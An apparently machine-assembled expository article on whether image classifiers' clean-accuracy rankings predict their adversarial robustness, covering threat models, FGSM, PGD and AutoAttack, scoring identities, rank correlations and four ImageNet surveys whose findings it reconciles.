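# Does a Model's Clean-Accuracy Rank Predict Its Adversarial Robustness?

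## How clean accuracy and adversarial robustness are ranked

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually choose among classifiers by comparing their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures held back from training. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures it labels correctly. Research on the subject relies on a few public collections: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

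Clean accuracy does not measure how a model handles adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how a network that generalises well to new pictures can be confused by pictures that look the same as ordinary ones. They suggested that such inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though they lie close to virtually every picture in it. If so, they would hardly affect clean accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that a simple attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4%.

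For someone choosing a model, the practical question is whether a model that beats another on clean images also beats it under attack. Answering it requires a precise description of the attack, a measure of the damage, and a measure of how closely the clean and adversarial rankings agree.

### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim that a model is robust must specify the attacks it covers. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the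 attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

Capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate the literature:

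- ℓ∞ norm: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2 norm: the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²)

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of models built to resist attack, sets the attack budgets at ℓ∞ = 8/255 and ℓ2 = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and at ℓ∞ = 4/255 for ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours) by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 steps produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker, however, can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, altering them by more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

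The effect of a given ℓ2 distance also depends on the size of the picture. A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by about 1.2 steps out of 255, but over a 224-by-224 colour photograph it moves each value by less than a fifth of a step. So a ranking only makes sense within one threat model, and models' scores under different norms should not be listed in the same column.

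Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label stays the same. No model could be robust to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real attacks. They defend the setting by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, though withstanding small changes does not guarantee wider robustness.

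### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for picture x moves away from the correct label y. Most attacks use the same method, but hold θ fixed and change x to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step:

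x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss grows as each pixel value increases. For small changes δᵢ, the loss rises by roughly Σ δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for value i. If no |δᵢ| may exceed ε, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope, which is what the formula does. With n pixel values and slopes of average size m, the loss rises by about ε·m·n. This grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

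That reasoning is exact for a linear model and approximate for a deep network, whose slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that puts the picture back inside the budget if a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The search often begins at a random point inside the budget and may restart from several. FGSM is the case of a single step of size ε from the original picture.

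A network's measured robustness depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. They had produced it by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training, whereas standard training uses only unmodified data. The network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Carlini and colleagues accordingly warn against using FGSM alone, partly because some defences beat it through gradient masking, which makes the gradient point in a useless direction near each picture but leaves adversarial examples that a better search can find.

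Poor PGD settings can make a model look robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two in particular, a fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's raw output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every gradient entry was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work again.

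Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss built from the raw scores z:

DLR = −(score of correct label − best score among the others) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change this ratio, which removes the scaling problem. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of it, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture. Each attack runs only on the pictures where every earlier attack failed.

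Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Errors that large can change a ranking substantially, since less than six percentage points separate 30th place from 60th on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so results tables report accuracy under a stated attack. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues point out.

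In practice three quantities come out of one experiment:

- clean accuracy = pictures correct before the attack ÷ all pictures
- attack success rate (ASR) = correct pictures that the attack turns into errors ÷ pictures correct before the attack
- robust accuracy = pictures correct both before and after the attack ÷ all pictures

A simple identity ties them together. Of N test pictures, the model gets N × (clean accuracy) right. The attack breaks a fraction ASR of those, which leaves N × (clean accuracy) × (1 − ASR). Divide by N:

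robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this form. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example in the guide to the RobustBench software. Their model classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. The first attack makes it misclassify 19 of the 46, and a second attack succeeds on one of the remaining 27. Together the attacks succeed on 20 of the 46, an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.5%. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share that withstood both attacks gives 0.92 × 0.565 = 0.52, which matches the 26 of 50 pictures the model still classifies correctly.

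The identity depends on attacking only the pictures the model originally classified correctly, or at least on counting the others as errors whatever happens to them. Some papers instead count any change of prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another. Others divide by all test pictures, which would make the ASR in the example above 40% (20 successes out of 50). The difference is small for two accurate models but not for a model with 60% clean accuracy, so anyone comparing success rates across papers has to check the denominator first.

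Robust accuracy and ASR can rank the same models differently, even when both are clearly defined. For example, a model with 95% clean accuracy and a 60% ASR has a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, while a model with 80% clean accuracy and a 55% ASR has a robust accuracy of 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%. The first model ranks higher on robust accuracy despite its worse ASR, and would still do so with an ASR of up to 62%.

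Whether to rank models by robust accuracy or ASR depends on what the user wants. Robust accuracy suits someone who will run the model under attack, because it counts correct answers. To find out whether accurate models are more fragile, the user needs ASR, which removes the advantage of higher clean accuracy. But a model that returns the same label for every picture has an ASR of zero, because no perturbation ever changes its answer, even though its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some of them ended up returning the same label for every picture.

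Robustness can also be measured by minimum distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision on a picture. Researchers search for this perturbation on each picture and report the mean or median size, instead of fixing a budget and counting failures. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of pictures that the model gets right and whose minimum distortion is larger than ε, so the list of minimum distortions gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise that list by the distortion at which 90% of attacks have succeeded. A table with one ε shows a single point on each model's curve of robust accuracy against ε. Two curves may cross, in which case the models' order depends on ε.

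### Weak attacks and strong attacks

Clean accuracy is a factor of robust accuracy in this identity, so a correlation between the two is partly a correlation of clean accuracy with itself.

When an attack is weak, clean accuracy can determine how models rank on robust accuracy. If ASR is close to zero for every model, each model's robust accuracy is nearly the same as its clean accuracy. Suppose one model has 80% clean accuracy and another has 70%. If the attack succeeds on less than 12.5% of the pictures the first model classifies correctly, that model keeps more than 70% robust accuracy. The second model then ranks lower even if the attack never succeeds against it.

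The effect does not stop there. Write S for the surviving share, 1 − ASR, and take logarithms:

log(robust accuracy) = log(clean accuracy) + log S

Suppose that S is unrelated to clean accuracy across a set of models. The correlation between the logarithms of clean and robust accuracy is then a / √(a² + s²), where a is the standard deviation of log(clean accuracy) and s is that of log S. This is always positive. It is 0.97 if s is a quarter of a, 0.71 if they are equal, and 0.20 if s is five times a. Clean and robust accuracy should therefore correlate positively even when clean accuracy has no bearing on fragility, and the size of the correlation depends on how much clean accuracy and S vary across the chosen models under the chosen attack. Studies can avoid this misreading by also reporting the correlation between clean accuracy and ASR, but many report only one of the two correlations.

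Strong attacks can create a floor effect. As the attack success rate (ASR) approaches 100%, robust accuracy approaches zero for every model, and the models can no longer be ranked. The standard-trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy, which puts it last out of 99. Four other models with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% rank level with it or just above it, all with robust accuracy below 1.5%, so the order among these five means little.

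*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studies whether robust networks resemble one another, but its results also show how a floor in robust accuracy affects the statistics. They trained seven network designs on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked them with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Clean accuracy ranged from 81% to 94%, while accuracy under attack ranged from 0.02% to 2.84%, or 2 to 284 pictures in a test set of 10,000. Ranking the seven models on both measures gives a rank correlation of about −0.3 (the next part gives the formulas), which looks like evidence that accurate models are more fragile. Some of the gaps, such as 284 pictures against 100, are too large for sampling noise. But the surviving pictures are those on which one particular search failed to find an adversarial example, and a slightly larger budget would probably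 cause the models to misclassify most of them.

Lowering the budget until the models' accuracies differ solves this problem, as does reporting minimum distortion, which has no such floor. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget over the whole range, which shows the budgets at which a comparison is informative.

### Measuring how far two orderings agree

Klabunde and colleagues also trained four designs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At the same ℓ2 budget of 0.25, these models' robust accuracy is well above zero. All four figures below are for standard training. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy above 73% for all four designs at the same budget, as a later section discusses. The ASR column is calculated from the identity.

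| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Clean rank | Rank under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% | 31.0% | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-16-BN | 82.52% | 41.36% | 49.9% | 2 | 4 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% | 36.1% | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% | 41.9% | 4 | 3 |

VGG-16-BN ranks second of four models on clean images and last under attack, while the other three stay in the same order relative to each other. Two standard statistics measure how closely the two rankings agree, each on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (identical order).

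Kendall's τ looks at pairs. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair either keeps its order (concordant) or swaps it (discordant):

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four models make six pairs. Four pairs have the same order in the clean-accuracy and robustness rankings. The other two, VGG-16-BN with Wide ResNet-50-2 and VGG-16-BN with ResNet-50, are reversed, so Kendall's τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

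Spearman's ρ looks at how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences here are 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Because ρ squares the differences, one model that falls a long way lowers it more than several that slip by one place. Both measures ignore the sizes of the gaps in accuracy. This suits a question about order, but it hides that VGG-16-BN is ten points behind Wide ResNet-50-2 under attack and two points ahead of it on clean pictures.

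Ranking the models from lowest ASR to highest gives the same order as ranking them from highest accuracy under attack to lowest. The best clean accuracy is only 5% higher than the worst in relative terms, whereas the largest share of correct predictions that survive the attack is 38% higher than the smallest, so clean accuracy has little effect on the ranking under attack in this set.

Four models are too few to support a general conclusion. If the order under attack were random, τ would be 0.33 or higher in 9 of the 24 possible orderings. Without VGG-16-BN, both τ and ρ rise to 1. The top of the clean ranking is also uncertain. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images, and sampling noise on a set that size could produce a lead of about 0.78 points, which is DenseNet-161's lead over VGG-16-BN. A second training run might well swap them.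 The same paper lists seven standard-trained models for the full ImageNet at the same budget, and for those τ works out to 0.71 and ρ to 0.86.

### The whole ordering, the top model and the near-equals

People who ask whether accuracy predicts robustness may have any of three questions in mind, and the literature often slides between them.

One question is whether models ranked by clean accuracy stay in the same order when ranked by adversarial robustness. This is the natural question for a scientist who wants to know if accuracy and robustness have a common cause. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ measure how closely the two rankings agree.

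Another question is whether the most accurate model is also the most robust. Someone who always deploys the top model on a benchmark cares mainly about this, and a rank correlation can badly mislead them. If 100 models keep their clean-data order under attack, except that the most accurate one drops to last place, ρ is 0.94 and τ is 0.96. Both values indicate near-perfect agreement, even though the most accurate model is the least robust. The reverse can also happen, with the most accurate model staying first while the others are reordered at random.

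Developers usually choose among models whose clean accuracies are within a point or two of each other. Clean accuracy can correlate strongly with robust accuracy over a wide range and still not predict it within such a narrow band. In the ImageNet100 table, the model with the highest clean accuracy also has the highest robust accuracy. But VGG-16-BN, which is less than a point behind it on clean images, is 16 points behind under attack. VGG-16-BN is also two points more accurate than Wide ResNet-50-2 on clean images but ten points less accurate under attack.

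## Surveys of published ImageNet models

Research groups publish the trained weights and accuracies of their ImageNet models, so anyone with enough computing time can attack a large collection of them and check whether the more accurate models are more robust. Surveys from 2016 and 2023 found that larger perturbations were needed to fool more accurate models, but a 2018 survey found the opposite. A fourth survey, from 2025, covers 326 models, including many recent pretrained image encoders, and its tables help explain the contradiction.

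### Opposite answers from nearly the same networks

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) attacked eight networks whose clean accuracy ranged from 56.8% (AlexNet) to 74.9% (ResNet-152). The other six were two VGG networks, two separately trained copies of GoogLeNet and two shallower ResNets. The researchers chose 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, that all eight networks labelled correctly.

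Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks that take little compute, each of which pushes the image along a single direction until the label changes. The first was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The second, the gradient-value attack, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the pixels with the largest gradients change most. The third lowers the score of the correct class while raising that of the most similar wrong class. More accurate networks generally took larger perturbations to fool, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On one photograph of a tiger shark, with pixel values running from 0 to 255, the gradient-value attack needed a perturbation of ℓ2 length 15.8 to fool VGG-16, 60.9 for GoogLeNet, 111.4 for ResNet-50 and 165.9 for ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues gave no correlation coefficient. They suggested that accurate networks learn features that separate the classes more widely, which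 would improve both accuracy and robustness, but they did not test this.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a review of the field, repeated the result as a general finding without objection. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues concluded that gains in accuracy come with losses in robustness. They tested 18 networks, with accuracies ranging from 41.5% for a tiny MobileNet built for phones to 82.7% for NASNet, which was designed by automated search. The 18 again included AlexNet, both VGG networks and GoogLeNet, along with revised versions of the three ResNets.

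Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and attacked each network on the ones it labelled correctly. Their attacks were targeted, usually at a random wrong class. For ℓ∞ they used an iterated form of FGSM, and for ℓ2 the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class. Both attacks succeeded almost every time on every network, so the researchers could not rank the models by success rate. Instead, they ran a binary search over the attack settings to find the smallest distortion that worked on each image, and compared the averages.

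AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 models. VGG-16 withstood larger distortions than the revised ResNet-152, although in the other survey it took a far smaller perturbation of the tiger shark image to fool VGG-16 than to fool ResNet-152. The two surveys therefore give conflicting results for designs they share, even though both used images from the same dataset.

### The accuracy–robustness frontier

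Su and colleagues summarised their result in a formula. They picked out the models on the accuracy–robustness frontier, meaning those for which no other model is both more accurate and more robust. There were six: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. Through these they fitted

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.9%, ln(0.431) is −0.842. The bracket comes to 3.76 and the distortion to about 0.038, or ten steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For NASNet, ln(0.173) is −1.754, the bracket comes to 1.11 and the distortion to about 0.011, or three steps. Each halving of the error rate lowers the distortion by 2.9 · ln 2 × 10⁻², which is 0.020.

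The fits for ℓ2 distortion and CLEVER also slope downward. CLEVER is a statistical estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial example must be, and it does not depend on any one attack. Its slope is much gentler, with AlexNet scoring only about twice as high as NASNet.

Choosing only models on the frontier, however, guarantees a downward slope. If one model were both more accurate and more robust than another, the other would not be on the frontier. The accuracy ranking along a frontier is therefore always the reverse of the robustness ranking, with a rank correlation of −1, even if the two measures are unrelated or positively correlated in the full set. The data still determine how steep the line is and how well a logarithm fits it.

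The fit leaves out two thirds of the 18 models, including MobileNet-0.50-160, which is 59.1% accurate and among the most fragile. If lower accuracy brought robustness, this network should be about as robust as AlexNet, whose accuracy is two points lower. Each of the other omitted models is also both less accurate and less robust than some model on the frontier. Su and colleagues do not report a correlation across all 18 models, so the formula describes the best combinations of accuracy and robustness available in 2018 and is not evidence that a randomly chosen accurate model will be fragile.

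The frontier contained six models, from AlexNet near the bottom of the accuracy table to NASNet at the top. If the most accurate model had also been the most robust, it would have been the only one on the frontier, so higher accuracy does not always bring greater robustness. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper versions withstood slightly larger ℓ∞ distortions and were mostly more accurate too. The negative relation between accuracy and robustness comes from differences between families.

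The formula also cannot hold for much more accurate models. It gives zero distortion at about 88% accuracy and negative distances above that, and models have since exceeded 88%.

### Larger surveys of newer models

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tested 283 networks, including 127 convolutional networks and 123 vision transformers. Nearly all came from a public library of pretrained models. The researchers attacked each network on 1,000 validation pictures, each from a different class, using three steps of PGD under an ℓ2 budget. For each picture, they ran a binary search over the budget to find the smallest perturbation that made the network choose the wrong label. They called the average ℓ2 norm of these perturbations the network's perturbation tolerance.

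Tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.70. The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA, labelled 89.57% of clean pictures correctly. Its tolerance rivalled that of adversarially trained ResNets whose accuracy was about 22 points lower. (Su's formula would give EVA a distortion of −0.004.)

The way tolerance is measured probably helps accurate models. The published algorithm compares the network's answer with the true label and has no step that removes pictures the network already gets wrong. For those pictures, the search would shrink the perturbation to almost nothing. If Linsley and colleagues left them in, each network's tolerance is roughly its accuracy multiplied by its average tolerance on the pictures it gets right, so clean accuracy is part of the score, as it is with robust accuracy. The effect would be modest, adding about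 13% to the tolerance of a network with 89.6% accuracy relative to one with 79%.

Linsley and colleagues also compared each successful perturbation with a map, collected from human volunteers, of the parts of the picture that people rely on to recognise the object, such as an animal's face. The match became worse as accuracy rose (ρ = −0.53). For MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79% accuracy, the average correlation between perturbation and map was 0.38. For EVA it was −0.15, because the attack mostly altered the background. An attacker thus has to make larger changes to fool an accurate network, but these changes fall on parts of the picture that people pay less attention to, which pixel distance alone would not show.

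The most recent of the four surveys is Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*. It covers 326 public models, among them self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 (trained first on unlabelled pictures) and vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each model faced FGSM and ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its score is

score = √( (accuracy under FGSM ÷ clean accuracy) × (accuracy under PGD ÷ clean accuracy) )

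Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly 1 − ASR (attack success rate), the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. High clean accuracy does not by itself raise this ratio. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of ρ = 0.44 between clean accuracy and this ratio across all 326 models.

A correlation of that size is little help in choosing among the best models. EVA-02 and a fine-tuned DINOv2 share the top accuracy of 88%, but EVA-02 scores 0.21 and DINOv2 scores 0.43. Among models with 85% accuracy, scores range from 0.04 for a wide ResNet pretrained on a larger dataset to 0.44 for the transformer MViTv2-L. A convolutional network with 82% accuracy has the highest score in the collection, 0.69.

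### Explanations for the disagreement

The four surveys differ in almost every choice an experimenter has to make.

| Survey | Models | Pictures | Attack | Measure | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozsa and colleagues | 8 | 10,000 training pictures that all eight get right | Search along one direction | Size of perturbation | Positive |
| Su and colleagues | 18 | Those of 1,000 validation pictures that each model gets right | Iterated, targeted | Smallest distortion found | Negative along the frontier |
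| Linsley and colleagues | 283 | 1,000 validation pictures | Three-step PGD | Mean smallest ℓ2 perturbation | ρ = 0.70 |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326 | Validation set | FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255 | Surviving share of accuracy | ρ = 0.44 |

The 2018 survey tested each network only on pictures it classified correctly, and NASNet classified many more correctly than AlexNet. The extra pictures are presumably hard ones, which even a good network is close to misclassifying, and they would lower NASNet's average distortion. Su and colleagues checked for this by repeating the experiment on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classify correctly, and the trend held. Their ℓ2 fit on those pictures puts AlexNet's distortion at 6.4 times NASNet's, close to the ratio in the main experiment, so the mix of pictures does not explain the negative result.

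One remaining uncontrolled difference is that Rozsa and colleagues used pictures from their networks' training data. An accurate network may fit its training pictures with a wider margin than new ones, which would make it look more robust than it is. This is conjecture, since none of the surveys compared training and validation pictures.

Networks take images of different sizes, which distorts ℓ2 comparisons because changing each of n pixel values by a typical amount s gives a perturbation of length s√n. Su and colleagues divided their ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels to adjust for this, but that overcorrects, since the result is proportional to s/√n and so falls as the image grows. Dividing by √n would have removed the effect of image size.

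Linsley and colleagues prepared images in each network's own format and do not mention dividing the ℓ2 length by pixel count. EVA takes images 336 pixels wide, rather than the common 224. At the larger size, the same change per pixel gives an ℓ2 length 1.5 times as great, but dividing that length by pixel count gives a value a third smaller than at 224. These effects match the directions of the two results, so the choice of convention looks like a promising explanation for the difference.

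Differences in input size are too small to reverse the 2018 result. NASNet normally takes images 331 pixels wide and AlexNet 227, so NASNet's have about 2.1 times as many pixels. Removing the division by pixel count reduces AlexNet's advantage on the 327 shared images from a factor of 6.4 to about 3, which is still large. ℓ∞ distances need no such adjustment, and the formula gives AlexNet a 3.4-to-1 lead on them.

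For the 2023 survey the evidence is less complete. Its main text gives ρ = 0.72 between accuracy and ℓ∞ tolerance, which would settle the matter, but its appendix gives the same figure as the correlation between ℓ2 tolerance and ℓ∞ tolerance. Even on the second reading, a negative relation with ℓ∞ is ruled out. Three correlations among the same models constrain each other. If a correlates with b at r and b with c at q, the correlation of a with c is at least

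r·q − √( (1 − r²)(1 − q²) )

With r = 0.70 and q = 0.72, this minimum is 0.01. High resolution may have inflated the 0.70, by an amount nobody has measured, but it did not turn a negative relation into a positive one.

**Generation and pretraining data.** The networks surveyed in 2018 predate vision transformers and, for the most part, very large pretraining sets. Linsley and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance of recent networks to larger models and datasets. This cannot explain why the 2016 and 2018 surveys disagree, because they tested much the same designs. The 2025 scores from Hesse and colleagues allow a more direct test because they cover 14 of the 18 designs from 2018. The table below lists the six from the frontier.

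| Model | Accuracy in 2018 survey | ℓ∞ distortion from the 2018 formula | Score in 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.19 |

Values in the 2018 column fall steadily as accuracy rises, while those in the 2025 column mostly rise, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with accuracy. Across all 14 shared designs, the accuracies and scores listed by Hesse and colleagues correlate at about 0.6. The two studies tested different trained copies, and the 2025 study used the original version of ResNet-152, but these differences seem too small to reverse a whole ranking. The correlation among old designs can therefore be positive or negative, depending on how researchers measure robustness.

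More pretraining data does not reliably improve robustness either. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 pairs of transformers, with one of each pair trained on the standard ImageNet of 1.3 million pictures and the other on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset raised average accuracy from 81% to 84%, but the robustness score fell from 0.21 to 0.17, a drop of weak statistical significance. For 14 pairs of convolutional networks, accuracy rose by two points and the score barely changed. Self-supervised pretraining followed by full fine-tuning raised the score from 0.16 to 0.24 over 25 comparisons, but under AutoAttack both groups averaged 0.07. Scale may plausibly have made recent networks more tolerant of perturbations, but this remains a conjecture because Linsley and colleagues did not vary scale while holding design and training fixed. They also found transformers more tolerant than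 convolutional networks, a disputed finding that the next section discusses.

A line fitted only to models on the accuracy-robustness frontier must have a negative slope. This does not explain everything Su and colleagues saw, since AlexNet withstood the largest distortions of their 18 models. Model selection also affected the larger surveys. Hesse and colleagues included adversarially trained models, which lower the correlation. In eleven matched comparisons, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the robustness score from 0.12 to 0.52. The value of ρ therefore depends on how many of these models a survey includes.

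Hesse and colleagues also showed that a correlation can depend heavily on which models are included. An earlier study had linked adversarial robustness to robustness against ordinary image damage, such as blur and compression. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two on a set of models similar to that study's, but 0.01 on all 326 models.

The 2023 collection contains 28 variants of one transformer family and 22 of one convolutional family, and Su and colleagues had found that models in the same family have similar robustness. The 283 networks therefore amount to far fewer than 283 independent observations, and the reported p-value of below 0.001 overstates the certainty of the result.

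A weak attack overestimates the perturbation a network can withstand, which distorts the ranking if the error is larger for some networks than for others. Rozsa and colleagues measured the gradient only once and searched along a straight line, so they could miss a much closer adversarial example. They noted that their attacks could also fail outright, either because the gradient was exactly zero or because no step along it, however long, would change the label. Su and colleagues found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, and that larger steps lowered its success rate. Ten iterations were enough to achieve a high success rate on every network.

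The best evidence that such errors differ between models comes from Hesse and colleagues. They tested 19 convolutional designs in a standard version and in versions trained with three modern recipes, which alter the training images more heavily, use a different loss and make up to 600 passes through the data. The longest recipe raised average accuracy only from 79% to 80%, but it raised the robustness score from 0.12 to 0.47. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.03 to 0.55, higher than the 0.36 of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes move the decision boundaries further from the images.

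Their AutoAttack results do not support that explanation. Under AutoAttack, models trained with the longest recipe averaged 0.05, barely above the 0.03 of the standard versions, while adversarially trained models averaged 0.68. The adversarially trained models had averaged only 0.52 under the weaker attacks. A stronger attack would hardly produce a higher score at the same perturbation budget, so AutoAttack probably ran with a smaller one. The recipe-trained networks still scored near zero, which means that there were adversarial examples close to the original images that FGSM and ten-step PGD had failed to find, as one would expect from gradient masking.

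The average score across all the models fell from 0.20 to 0.04 under AutoAttack, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only ρ = 0.64. Hesse and colleagues report that their statistically significant correlations led to the same conclusions with either attack. But most of the models are now close to the floor, where small differences decide the order. The 2018 formula also suggests that a strong attack with a budget of 8/255 (0.031) should defeat five of the six frontier models on most images. Their fitted distortion is below that budget even for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. NASNet's 0.19 may then reflect the difficulty of finding an adversarial example more than the distance to the nearest one, particularly since half of the score comes from FGSM. If 36% of the correct answers remained correct under FGSM and 10% under PGD, the score would be 0.19.

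Attack strength is therefore the leading explanation for the conflict between the 2016 and 2018 results, but it is unproven because none of the surveys retested the eight networks from 2016 on the same images with a stronger attack. The change from untargeted to targeted attacks may also have contributed, but no survey isolated its effect.

Attack strength explains less of the conflict between the 2018 and 2023 results. Three-step PGD is weak by current standards, but when Linsley and colleagues compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 of their networks and 100 images, tolerances to the two attacks correlated at 0.71. If accuracy and PGD tolerance also correlate at 0.70 in this smaller group, the inequality above allows a correlation between accuracy and Carlini–Wagner tolerance of anywhere from about 0 to 1. For these newer networks, that range rules out a strongly negative relation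 like the one along the 2018 frontier, but it leaves open the possibility of no relation at all.

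## How perturbation size and attack strength reorder models

Two studies may rank the same models differently because one allows larger perturbations or uses an attack that is better at finding adversarial examples. The models' order can really change with perturbation size. But if two attacks give different orders at the same perturbation size and on the same images, at least one of them has missed adversarial examples.

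### Robustness curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing a model's score at one perturbation budget with a robustness curve, which plots its performance against the budget ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) built a benchmark around such curves, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) used them in ARES-Bench to compare 55 ImageNet models. Liu and colleagues draw each curve by running a binary search for the minimum distortion on each picture, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once.

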